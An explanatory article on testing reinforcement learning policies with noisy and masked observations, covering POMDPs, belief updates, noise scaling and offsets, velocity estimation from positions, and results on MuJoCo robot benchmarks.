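# Testing reinforcement learning policies with noisy and masked observations

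## States, observations and partial observability

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step, the agent picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts this network to increase the total reward.

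Suppose a motor can push a cart left or right along a straight track, and the goal is to keep the cart near a mark. Two numbers describe the cart's condition at any moment: its position x, measured from the mark, and its velocity v. The reward is 1 for every step the cart spends within 10 cm of the mark. One run from start to stop is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return, so the return of a 500-step episode cannot exceed 500. This example simplifies a standard exercise, Gym's *Cart Pole*, in which the cart also balances a hinged pole and the policy receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity). The current edition, Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, also gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart reaches the edge or the time runs out.

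Experiments have two phases. In training episodes, a learning algorithm updates the policy to increase its return. In evaluation episodes, the policy stays fixed and the experimenter records its returns, normally averaging them over many episodes. A tester can corrupt the policy's observations in either phase or both.

### From the Markov decision process to the POMDP

The standard mathematical model for this setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, which is called the Markov property. The cart has this property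 because its present position and velocity determine its next position, and its present velocity and the push determine its next velocity, regardless of how it got there.

For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually discount later rewards, so that the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. This equals the expected total reward of a run that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. An agent that receives the full state gains nothing from memory here, because there is always an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state.

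A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the same states, actions, transitions and rewards as an MDP, but the agent receives an observation o instead of the state s. The environment draws o from an observation distribution p(o | s). The next state and the reward still depend on the hidden state s, regardless of what the agent observes.

Suppose the cart has no velocity sensor and is 30 cm to the left of the mark. The motor should brake if the cart is rolling fast towards the mark, but push hard to the right if it is rolling away. Both situations produce the same observation, so a policy that uses only the latest observation has to treat them alike. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Choosing randomly among actions helps somewhat, because a deterministic policy without memory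 tends to get stuck in loops, but effective behaviour needs memory.

*PriPG-RL* (2026) notes that, for policies without memory, the apparent physics of the task changes as training changes the policy. If the policy observes that the cart is 30 cm to the left but not how fast it is moving, the usual result of pushing right depends on the cart's usual speed at that point, which depends on the policy. The estimates of future reward that guide learning also become noisier, because one observation now stands for several states with different expected rewards, and training can become unstable.

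### Belief and memory

What should the agent remember? In principle the whole history of observations and actions, but there is an exact summary of it, the belief: a probability distribution b(s) over hidden states. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = p(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief. The factor p(o | s′) then gives more weight to states in which the new observation is more likely, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to 1.

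Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells in which the third cell is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be in cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not find the goal, so its belief over the four cells becomes (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). It moves east again, still does not find the goal, and its belief becomes (0.10, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The two observations were identical, but the second raised the probability that the agent is in cell 4, at the eastern end, because a move east from cell 2 would probably have reached the goal.

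Once the agent has the correct belief, nothing else about the past can raise its expected reward. The most likely state alone is a poor substitute for the belief because it leaves out the agent's uncertainty. For example, a robot may be fairly sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Its best action may be to go and read a sign, but it has no reason to do so if its policy treats the most likely state as certain.

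Exact beliefs are rarely practical. The update requires T and p(o | s), which a learning agent does not have. Even with both, planning in a general POMDP is PSPACE-complete, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and no efficient general method is known for problems in that class. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses a policy that compresses the history into a learned vector, which *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a summary, with no guarantee that the vector keeps whatever matters for the next action.

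How much memory a policy needs depends on what is missing from its observations. A feed-forward network maps its current input to an action and retains nothing. The simplest remedy is frame stacking, which feeds the network the last few observations together. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, recall that an early system for Atari games stacked four frames. For the cart without a velocity sensor, two frames are enough, since the velocity is the difference between two positions divided by the time between them. But if each position reading has a typical error of 1 cm and readings are 0.05 seconds apart, the calculated velocity has a typical error of 28 cm per second, and the policy needs a longer record to average over.

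Recurrent networks update a fixed-size memory vector with each new observation and action. They can in principle retain information indefinitely, but only as much as the vector can hold. Transformers instead take a window of past inputs and learn which of them to use. A memory policy is any policy that uses past observations as well as the current one.

### Noise and masks as observation distributions

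Common robustness tests start from a task in which the policy receives the full state, or near enough, and then disturb the observation. In the language of POMDPs, the tester is choosing p(o | s). Three versions of the cart show how:

- With observation noise, the policy receives (x, v) plus random numbers. If these come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then p(o | s) is a bell curve of width σ around the true state.
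- With a fixed mask over the velocity, the policy always receives x alone, or (x, 0) if the tester fills the gap with a zero. All the probability sits on one observation, but many states share it.
- With a velocity sensor that fails at random in three steps out of ten, p(o | s) puts probability 0.7 on (x, v) and 0.3 on (x, 0).

The track, motor and reward are the same in all three cases. An MDP becomes a POMDP when the agent receives observations drawn from a fixed p(o | s) instead of the state, so adding a fixed random disturbance to the observations of a fully observed task produces a POMDP. This applies to noise as well as masking, even though the agent still receives every number under noise. If σ is 10 cm and the cart's reading is 5 cm to the right of the mark, there is still about a 31% chance that the cart is on the left, assuming all positions were equally likely beforehand. Averaging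 25 readings of a cart at rest would reduce the typical error to 2 cm, which a policy with memory can do but a feed-forward policy cannot.

"Fixed" means that the rule does not change in response to the policy. Each step's disturbance may still depend on the previous one. For example, a failed sensor might stay failed for several steps. Including the sensor's condition in the hidden state makes the task a POMDP again.

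*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty tasks for robustness testing, includes a module that takes the true state sₜ and returns a disturbed one, for instance sₜ plus normal or uniform noise. The policy then acts on the disturbed state. Other modules disturb the reward, the action or the environment itself, which are different tests. In the paper's formal description, the policy chooses its action from the current disturbed state alone. This choice excludes policies with memory, which may do better on the disturbed task.

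When observations are noisy or masked, some of the fall in a policy's score may be a loss that no policy could have avoided. An agent that sees the true state could always sample a disturbed observation from p(o | s) and act on that, so the best possible return under the disturbance cannot exceed the best possible return without it, and may well be lower.

### Partial observability that belongs to the task

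Partial observability arises in real applications even when nobody adds noise or masks. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives two examples: a medical decision-support system that receives lab results and symptoms but cannot observe the disease itself, and a dialogue system that must infer what users want from what they type. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) sort the forms that researchers study into eight categories. Two of these are noisy readings and hidden positions or velocities. The rest include objects that block the view, things that an agent must keep track of after they leave the screen, mazes in which it must work out where it is, and opponents whose strategy it does not know. They report that researchers have tested most algorithms for partial observability only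 on the simple forms, masks and Gaussian noise.

The difference is more than one of realism. An agent that cannot see past a wall can walk round it. In RockSample, a classic test problem in which a rover must tell good rocks from bad, the sensor becomes more reliable as the rover approaches, so part of the skill is deciding when a closer look is worth the trip. Against noise of constant size, or a mask that never lifts, no movement buys a better reading. The hidden thing may also behave differently. An opponent's intention can persist through a whole game and shape every move, and an agent can probe for it, whereas fresh sensor noise at each step has no pattern to discover. (With several cooperating agents, each receiving its own observation, the model becomes a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP.)

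Artificial disturbances are convenient because the tester has the full state and can run the same task with and without the disturbance. In a hospital, there is no undisturbed version to compare with. Tao and colleagues use this sort of comparison to define a criterion for benchmarks called memory improvability. A benchmark meets it if agents with more state information score clearly higher.

The two kinds can also overlap. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, observe that many common benchmarks are effectively fully observable. They blanked random patches of the camera image in four simulated control tasks, only during training, to make the agent learn a better model of the task's dynamics, and evaluated with whole images. Returns improved on three tasks. On the fourth, which involves a cart and a pendulum, the masks made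 almost no difference. They suspect this is because the pendulum can already swing out of the camera's view, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### The simulated robots and the learning algorithms

Much of the evidence on disturbed observations comes from four robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies. Their documentation, Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D* and *Ant*, gives these default settings:

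| Robot | Body | Numbers in the observation | Joints with motors | Main causes of an early end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Flat two-legged runner | 17 (8 positions, 9 velocities) | 6 | None |
| Hopper | One leg | 11 (5 positions, 6 velocities) | 3 | Torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted by 0.2 radians |
| Walker2d | Two legs | 17 (8 positions, 9 velocities) | 6 | Torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted beyond 1 radian |
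| Ant | Four legs, moves in three dimensions | 105 (13 positions, 14 velocities, 78 contact forces) | 8 | Torso outside 0.2–1.0 m |

"Positions" include joint angles. All four robots earn reward for moving forward and lose a little for using large forces. Every robot except HalfCheetah also earns 1 for each step it stays upright. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A Hopper that tips over after one bad stretch of observations loses all the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, while a HalfCheetah that stumbles can recover.

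Even without noise or masking, HalfCheetah's policy does not receive the complete state, because its observations exclude the robot's position along the track by default. This omission is harmless because the ground is the same everywhere and the reward depends on speed. Whether a missing variable matters depends on how it affects the dynamics and the reward.

Ant's observation has changed between versions of the software. Version 4 dropped the contact forces by default, leaving 27 numbers, and version 5 restored them. Masking half of the observation is therefore a very different test in the two versions.

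One of the two learning algorithms that recur is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO runs the current policy to collect a fresh batch of experience, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better actions more probable. If an update has already moved an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in the direction indicated by the estimate, PPO removes the incentive to move it further. With this limit, called clipping, PPO averaged 0.82 on seven MuJoCo tasks, against −0.39 for the same method without any limit, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The policy was a small feed-forward network with two layers of 64 units.

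Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced soft actor-critic (SAC) in *Soft Actor-Critic*. Unlike PPO, SAC stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it tends to need fewer steps in the environment. It also maximises the reward plus an entropy bonus, which encourages random actions where this reduces the reward only slightly. Haarnoja and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such policies withstand errors in the model of the environment, but that argument does not cover errors in the observations.

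In their basic form, both algorithms treat their input as if it were the state. Neither requires a feed-forward network, however. Tao and colleagues train recurrent networks and transformers with PPO, and Bhethanabhotla and colleagues also use PPO to train several recurrent designs on versions of Walker and HalfCheetah that supply only velocities.

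## Adding random noise to observations

At each step of a noise test, the tester draws a random number for each dimension of the observation oₜ. The policy receives oₜ + εₜ instead of oₜ, where εₜ is the vector of these numbers.

Papers often describe the noise in a few symbols, such as "Gaussian, σ = 0.1". This omits the mean of the noise, the units of σ, whether the noise is correlated from one step to the next, and whether it is added at every step, even though these details can matter more than the value of σ.

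### Gaussian or uniform

In Robust Gymnasium, the tester sets a mean and standard deviation for Gaussian noise, or a minimum and maximum for uniform noise. Uniform noise on [−a, a] has a standard deviation of a/√3, so it never exceeds 1.73 standard deviations. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and about 0.27% of draws lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. An episode of HalfCheetah has 1,000 steps with 17 observed values each, so it includes about 46 such draws. In Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, these rare large errors may matter more than the typical ones.

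A paper's σ can be a standard deviation or a variance, so its meaning is worth checking. Gu and colleagues call it the variance when they define the noise and the standard deviation when they report their experiments. They probably used it as the standard deviation. If a σ of 0.15 were the variance, the standard deviation would be 0.39, more than twice as large.

### Why the same σ is mild for one reading and ruinous for another

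Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to every reading in a set of simple control tasks. In their cart-pole task, an episode ends when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. If both are halfway to their limits, an error of one standard deviation in the angle reading is enough to show the pole leaning the wrong way, which happens about 16% of the time. Showing the cart on the wrong side of the centre would take an error of 12 standard deviations, which in practice never happens.

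In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) raised σ from 0 to 0.5 on all four raw numbers of CartPole. The mean return of a PPO policy trained without noise fell from nearly 500 to about 160. A σ of 0.5 is more than twice the pole angle that ends the episode, but only about a fifth of the distance from the center to the edge. The noise on the angle therefore probably contributed far more to the drop in return than the noise on the position, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it added noise to all four numbers together.

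*Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (Lian, Liu and Sun, 2026) has the same problem with units. In its task, a robot fits a cylinder about 170 mm wide into a hole only 0.1 mm wider. The researchers added noise with the same σ to all 12 numbers in the state, which include both positions and orientations. In the last 400 of 2,000 training episodes, the success rate was 99% without noise, 87% at σ = 0.05, 62% at 0.1 and 33% at 0.2. They take the results at 0.1 and 0.2 as a sign of robustness because noise of that size equals or exceeds the gap, but an angle can't be compared with a gap in millimetres as a position can.

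One remedy is to give the noise in each dimension its own standard deviation, σᵢ = c · sᵢ, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of dimension i over many clean episodes and c is a single number for the whole test. With c = 0.1, the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation one tenth of that dimension's normal spread.

Many training programs already do the equivalent by normalising observations. They subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation before passing the result to the network. The effect of the noise then depends greatly on whether it is added before or after this step. Suppose that under a good policy the cart's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the pole's angle has one of 0.02.

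| Reading | Spread | Noise of 0.1 added before normalising | Noise of 0.1 added after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.5 | 0.2 spreads | 0.1 spreads |
| Pole angle | 0.02 | 5 spreads | 0.1 spreads |

Two papers could both report σ = 0.1 on this task while their noise on the pole's angle differs by a factor of 50, depending on whether they add it before or after normalization. If the program keeps updating its normalization statistics while the noise is present, it divides the angle by the combined standard deviation of the angle and the noise, √(0.02² + 0.1²), or about 0.10, instead of by 0.02. This shrinks the pole's true movements in the network's input to a fifth of their former size.

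Scaling noise by the spread of each reading has two problems. First, the spread depends on the policy, so a policy that holds the pole nearly still would get less noise on the angle than a less steady one. To compare policies fairly, a tester should measure the spreads once, with a reference policy, and use those values for every policy. Second, a reading with a small spread can still be important. In a balancing task, the spread may be small because the policy is actively keeping that quantity steady.

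Another approach is to set the noise separately for each kind of sensor. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) uses 0.001 for a drone's position error and velocity, and 0.002 for its orientation error and angular velocity. The noise can also depend on the state. In one of its cart-pole tests, *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) increases the noise as the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angular velocity become more extreme. It first divides each quantity by a constant reflecting its normal size, so that none dominates because of its units.

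The number of dimensions also affects how strong a given σ is. Independent noise on d dimensions has a typical total length of σ√d, which is 5.2σ for the version of Ant with 27 observation dimensions and 10.2σ for the version with 105. Comparing observation noise with other kinds of noise is even harder. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which re-examines Gu and colleagues' HalfCheetah results, warns that noise with the same standard deviation on observations, actions and rewards is not necessarily equally strong.

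### Averaging removes noise but not an offset

Zero-mean noise is as likely to push a reading up as down, while an offset, such as one from a badly mounted camera, pushes it the same way every time. To see why this difference matters, suppose a policy reads an unchanging quantity s several times, and each reading equals s + b + ε, where b is a constant offset and ε is independent zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ.

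The sum of n independent errors, each with variance σ², has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The random error of the average therefore has standard deviation σ/√n, so taking four times as many readings halves it. The offset b is the same in every reading, so averaging does not reduce it. The typical error of the average (its root mean square) is √(b² + σ²/n), which never falls below |b|.

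Some tests described as adding random noise mostly add a constant offset. In one experiment on Ant, Gu and colleagues drew the noise uniformly from [0.2, 0.8]. Its mean is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 and its standard deviation is (0.8 − 0.2)/√12, about 0.17. The mean squared error is 0.5² + 0.17² = 0.28, and the offset accounts for 0.25 of this, or 89%. Every reading that receives this noise is too high by at least 0.2. For a joint angle, the average shift is 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees. Averaging 25 readings would reduce the standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.035 but leave the offset at 0.5. Poor performance in such a test is therefore mainly evidence of how the policy handles offsets.

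Most quantities that a robot needs change over time, so a plain average of old readings lags behind. A filter instead predicts the next value and corrects that prediction with the new reading. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) describes a filter for a fluid-flow controller that gives each noisy reading a weight of one tenth and the prediction the rest. With the filter and no retraining, the controller reached a cost of 74.9, compared with 71.9 for a controller trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm. If the predictions were perfect, this weighting would reduce independent noise as much as averaging 19 readings. A constant offset would still get through, because the filter can compare the readings only with its own predictions, which earlier readings have already shifted.

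*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested noise and offsets on the same policies. A robotic hand with 22 joints has to cap a bottle, push a plunger into a syringe or cap a marker pen while holding both parts by itself. The policy is a recurrent network trained with PPO in simulation, and it receives the estimated position and axis of each part along with the hand's joint angles. During training, the estimated positions included Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm along each coordinate axis, redrawn at every step.

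In the first test, they varied the standard deviation of this noise. In the second, they kept the baseline noise and added a shift that stayed constant for the whole episode. They also trained a policy that receives only proprioception (the hand's joint angles) and no information about the parts. It is a useful reference point because a policy that scores lower would do better without the camera.

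With 3 cm of noise, three times the training level, performance on the Bottle and Syringe tasks stayed above 60%, but with large offsets the Syringe policy performed worse than the proprioception-only policy. On the Marker task, the score for reaching the goal was 964 with 3 cm of noise and 671 with a 3 cm offset. In the comparison with simpler policies, the full policy scored 1,280 and the proprioception-only policy scored 338.

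The two disturbances are similar in size. An offset of 3 cm along each axis with 1 cm of noise on top gives a typical error of 3.2 cm per axis, against 3.0 cm for the pure noise. They differ mainly in whether the error persists. The policy acts 15 times a second, so if a part stayed still for one second, averaging the observations would cut 3 cm of noise to about 0.8 cm but leave a 3 cm offset unchanged.

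Policies may still be able to cope with offsets. These policies were trained with zero-mean noise, not with a constant shift. A policy trained with a different random shift in each episode might learn to correct it, since the joint angles at which the fingers meet a part indicate roughly where the part is. Averaging may not fully explain the good results under noise. Pei and colleagues suspect that the policy's memory of its joint angles is responsible.

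Training with zero-mean noise can give some protection against an offset, because a policy that has learned to rely less on a reading reacts less when the reading shifts. Suppose a quantity normally varies around m with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ. If both are Gaussian, the best estimate from one reading o is m + α(o − m), with α = τ²/(τ² + σ²). An offset b moves this estimate by αb, which is half the offset when σ = τ. The drawback is that the policy still pulls readings towards m when they are clean.

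*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports something similar in imitation policies, which copy demonstrations instead of maximising reward. In the experiment, 24 policies were trained with noise and then given a persistent offset of 10 mm. Their behaviour fitted a learned anchor, which corresponds to m here, better than the explanation that they overestimate the noise. For one of the four combinations of learning method and task, however, the bias at clean readings was smaller than predicted.

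Real errors may not resemble random noise or a constant shift. Pei and colleagues hid parts of stationary objects from the camera and measured how far its position estimates moved. Most valid estimates stayed within 1.5 cm, but severe occlusion sometimes caused large errors or made the system lose the object. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian noise does not fully represent the errors of their real cameras.

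### Noise that persists and noise at intervals

Independent noise and a constant offset are two ends of a scale. In between lies noise that resembles its previous value, such as

εₜ = ρ εₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) ηₜ

where ηₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If the first value also has standard deviation σ, the second coefficient keeps it at σ at every step, so a histogram of the noise over many episodes would look the same for any ρ. At ρ = 0 the noise is independent. At ρ = 1 it becomes an offset that the tester draws once per episode.

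Averaging removes less noise as ρ rises. With ρ = 0.9, averaging a hundred readings reduces noise only about as much as averaging six independent ones. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) notes the same difficulty for learning algorithms that average over successive samples.

Even a policy without memory handles independent noise better than persistent noise. When the noise changes sign from step to step, the errors in the motor commands tend to alternate too, and the robot's inertia smooths many of them out. Persistent noise pushes the robot the same way for many steps. With independent noise, the result also depends on the control rate, because a robot that acts 100 times a second has far more readings to average than one that acts 15 times a second.

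These tests usually add independent noise, which is probably the easiest kind to withstand. In control theory, *Optimality of Affine Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) says it is unclear whether a controller that is robust to independent noise is sufficiently protected against correlated noise. In its simulations, controllers designed for correlated disturbances had lower control costs than standard designs when the disturbances were correlated, and were only slightly too cautious when they were not.

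A tester can also add noise only at every k-th step. Gu and colleagues did this on Ant, with PPO and σ = 0.15. Noise at every 50th step reduced the return more than noise at every 100th step, and they conclude that the frequency of noise is critical to robustness.

This comparison cannot separate the effect of the noise's timing from the effect of its amount. An Ant episode has at most 1,000 steps, so adding noise at every 50th step disturbs up to 20 observations, while adding it at every 100th disturbs up to 10. The first setting therefore contains twice as much noise. A better test would compare σ = 0.15 at every 50th step with σ = 0.21 at every 100th, which gives about the same total squared noise. It is also a little surprising that disturbing 2% of observations makes a visible difference, and some of that difference may be variation between training runs. A policy with memory should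 be able to discount such isolated errors easily, because they are inconsistent with the observations before and after them.

### How benchmarks have set the noise

Duan and colleagues made an early attempt to include noisy observations in a standard benchmark. They took five simple control tasks and made three partially observable versions of each. One version hid the velocities, and another varied the physics between episodes. The third added Gaussian noise to the observations and delayed the effect of each action by three steps. They used small recurrent networks for all these versions.

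Their scores do not show how much the noise reduced performance. In cart-pole balancing, episodes lasted up to 500 steps in the ordinary task but only 100 in the version with noise and delay. With a reward of about 10 per step, the maximum scores were roughly 5,000 and 1,000. The algorithm TRPO averaged 4,870 in the first and 606 in the second, so it fell from 97% of the maximum to 61%. A related algorithm, TNPG, rose from 80% to 92%. The network also differed between the versions, and the scores are averaged over all of training, so they mix the speed of learning with the quality of the final policy. Even without these problems, the delay would make it impossible to isolate the effect of the noise.

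*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL suite, which has separate settings for each challenge, including noise, delays and failing sensors. The suite's combined benchmark sets the standard deviation of the observation noise at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 for the easy, medium and hard levels. The noise is present both while the policy learns and during evaluation. The main tasks are swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk.

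Each difficulty alone, at its easy setting, left performance close to the best possible, but combining them lowered it substantially. The return of D4PG, one of the two algorithms tested, fell from 983 to 514 on the walker and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. Noise is again only one of the difficulties, so these figures show their combined effect and little about the effect of noise alone.

In another experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues left the real readings unchanged and added extra dimensions containing only random numbers. The algorithms still reached the best performance on every task except the humanoid, though sometimes more slowly. A network can learn to ignore a useless input, which it cannot do with noise in a reading it needs.

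Among later benchmarks, Robust Gymnasium gives the tester more control over the noise, including its mean and timing, and can restrict it to evaluation. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti et al., 2025) is instead a suite of realistic tasks whose inherent challenges include partial observability. Standard algorithms remained competitive with controllers that follow hand-written rules on these tasks.

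## Hiding fixed parts of the observation

Noise leaves every reading in place but makes it less reliable. A fixed mask removes some readings completely and leaves the others exact. In the standard version of this test, the experimenter splits a simulated robot's observation into positions and velocities and deletes one of the two groups. The same numbers stay hidden at every step of every episode, in training as well as in evaluation. (Masks that change over time, as when a sensor cuts out now and then, raise other problems.)

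The two groups are almost equal in size for all four MuJoCo robots, but Ant's contact forces belong to neither group. It matters whether the tester keeps these forces, because the forces on the feet partly reveal how the legs are placed.

Deleting readings changes the size of the network's input, so a policy trained on the full observation cannot run on the masked one. Experimenters therefore train a new agent for each mask. The resulting score measures how well an agent can learn to move without the missing readings, but it is weak evidence of what an already trained policy would do if its velocity sensors failed.

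### Getting velocity from positions

As with frame stacking, a policy that receives only the cart's position can estimate the velocity from two exact readings taken Δt seconds apart:

v ≈ (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) / Δt

This is strictly the average velocity over the last step. If the motor accelerated the cart at a constant rate a during that step, the final velocity is higher by aΔt/2. A policy that remembers its last action can add this correction, which is only 0.075 m/s for a step of 0.05 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s². A policy can therefore recover the full state by remembering one position and one action, so the mask does almost no harm to a policy with even a very short memory.

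This changes if the position readings are noisy. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the difference between two readings has variance 2σ², so the velocity estimate has a standard deviation of √2 · σ/Δt. With σ = 0.1 m and Δt = 0.05 s, that is about 2.8 m/s. A cart moving at 1 m/s covers 5 cm in one step, half the typical error of a single reading, so the estimate would get the direction of travel wrong more than a third of the time. Reading the sensor more often makes the two-reading estimate worse, since halving the time step doubles the error.

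A longer record helps a great deal. Fitting a straight line through n readings gives a velocity error of

σ√12 / (Δt √(n(n² − 1)))

For the same cart, the formula gives a velocity error of 2.8 m/s with two readings, 0.63 with five, 0.22 with ten and 0.08 with twenty. The error falls faster than with plain averaging because ten readings also span nine times as much time as two. But the formula assumes that the velocity stays constant during the readings. Ten readings take almost half a second, and a cart can brake in that time, so the policy also has to account for its own actions.

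Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, trained an agent on a cart of this kind. The position readings had a typical error of 0.05 and arrived every 0.05 seconds, so a velocity estimated from two readings had a typical error of about 1.4. The starting velocities had a standard deviation of only 1, so assuming the cart was standing still would have been more accurate than estimating its velocity from the first two readings.

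Their agent tracked the velocity with a particle filter, which approximates the belief with 32 guesses about the hidden state. At each step, the filter moves every guess forward using a learned model of the dynamics and gives more weight to guesses that fit the new observation. It then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights. The guesses stayed close to the true velocity while the cart was under control, but not in runs where the cart sped away. The estimates diverged when the agent used a feed-forward network and converged when it used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network.

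### Why hidden positions are a different problem

A policy that receives only velocities can add them up:

xₙ = x₀ + Δt · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

This sum requires the starting position x₀, which the policy never observes. It also accumulates the error from every velocity reading, whereas the difference between two positions includes only two errors. If each velocity reading has independent noise of 0.1 m/s, the error in the cart's position grows with the square root of the number of steps and reaches 0.16 m after 1,000 steps. A constant offset of 0.1 m/s causes an error of 5 m over the same number of steps. A constant offset in the position readings doesn't affect the velocity estimate, because it cancels in the subtraction.

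Without x₀, the cart policy cannot determine how far away the mark is, even with unlimited memory. The track is the same everywhere, so the cart's velocities do not depend on where it started. The policy could only infer the distance by hitting the end of the track, or from the rewards if it received them as inputs.

Gravity makes the hidden angle of a leaning pole easier to infer, because the pole's angular velocity changes faster the further it leans. For an idealised pole with all its weight at the top, 1 m from a fixed hinge, a lean of 0.1 radians changes the angular velocity by about 0.05 radians per second in one 0.05-second step. An agent could infer the lean from two exact velocity readings if it had learned how the pole falls and remembered what the motor did.

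The simulated robots fall between these cases. Their tilt and joint angles affect how they fall and push off the ground, so later velocities contain some information about these positions. The robots also start each episode in nearly the same pose, which gives the sum of velocities a good starting value. Velocity readings include forward speed, which earns the robots most of their reward. Hiding positions therefore makes a policy rely more on memory, but it does not necessarily lower scores.

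The position of something outside the robot can be harder to recover. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions*, hid some coordinates of the target's position in four tasks for a simulated robot hand. Their planner, which uses a short history of observations, actions and rewards, had a mean normalised score of 119.5 with the full observation and 75.3 with the coordinates hidden. Two planners designed for fully observed tasks fell from about 117 to 64 and 55. History seems to help, although the planners also differ in other ways. The loss depended heavily on the task, with the history-based planner's score falling 10% for opening a door but 53% for moving an object to a target.

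### Results on the masked robots

In 2016, Duan and colleagues hid velocities in simple control tasks. Tao and colleagues trace the version with simulated robots to Han, Doya and Tani's *Variational recurrent models for solving partially observable control tasks* (2020). Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov's *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2022) argued for ordinary recurrent agents, which learn a policy directly from reward, without a separate model of the environment. These agents became the usual baselines for newer methods on these tasks, and two of the 2026 experiments below take their baselines or masks from this work.

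One of these experiments concerns agents that cannot store their experience. Programs normally train a recurrent network by saving a stretch of experience and working backwards through it to find how each memory weight affected later outputs. A streaming agent cannot do this because it discards each step after learning from it. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (Farr, Reddi and colleagues, 2026) instead updates a running record of how sensitive the memory is to each of its weights. The computation this requires normally grows with the fourth power of the number of memory units. The paper makes it manageable by using a network in which each memory unit feeds back only into itself.

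They trained this agent on position-only and velocity-only versions of Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They compared it with PPO, which trained the same type of recurrent network on batches of experience. In their labels, as in several other papers, "P" means that the agent sees positions but not velocities. They ran each setting five times, for 2 million steps each time.

The streaming agent matched PPO on position-only HalfCheetah, where both scored about 2,000, and trailed it on velocity-only HalfCheetah, as expected if velocities are easier to recover than positions. The pattern was reversed on Walker2d. The streaming agent failed to learn the position-only version, on which PPO reached about 1,000, but it beat PPO on the velocity-only version, scoring about 800. On Hopper and Ant it trailed PPO under both masks, with a larger gap on Ant.

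The Walker2d scores are hard to interpret. With the default reward, a robot that stands upright for a full episode earns about 1,000, so a robot can score 800 or 1,000 without walking.

The same caution applies to Tan and Xu's results on Ant. They tested their particle filter, now with 16 guesses, on the same four robots in short runs of about 50,000 steps. Near the end of training, their Ant agent averaged 893 with positions hidden and 822 with velocities hidden. With only three runs each, the 95% margins were 177 and 268, so the two results are indistinguishable. An Ant that stood still would score about as well, though Tan and Xu describe the policy as high-return.

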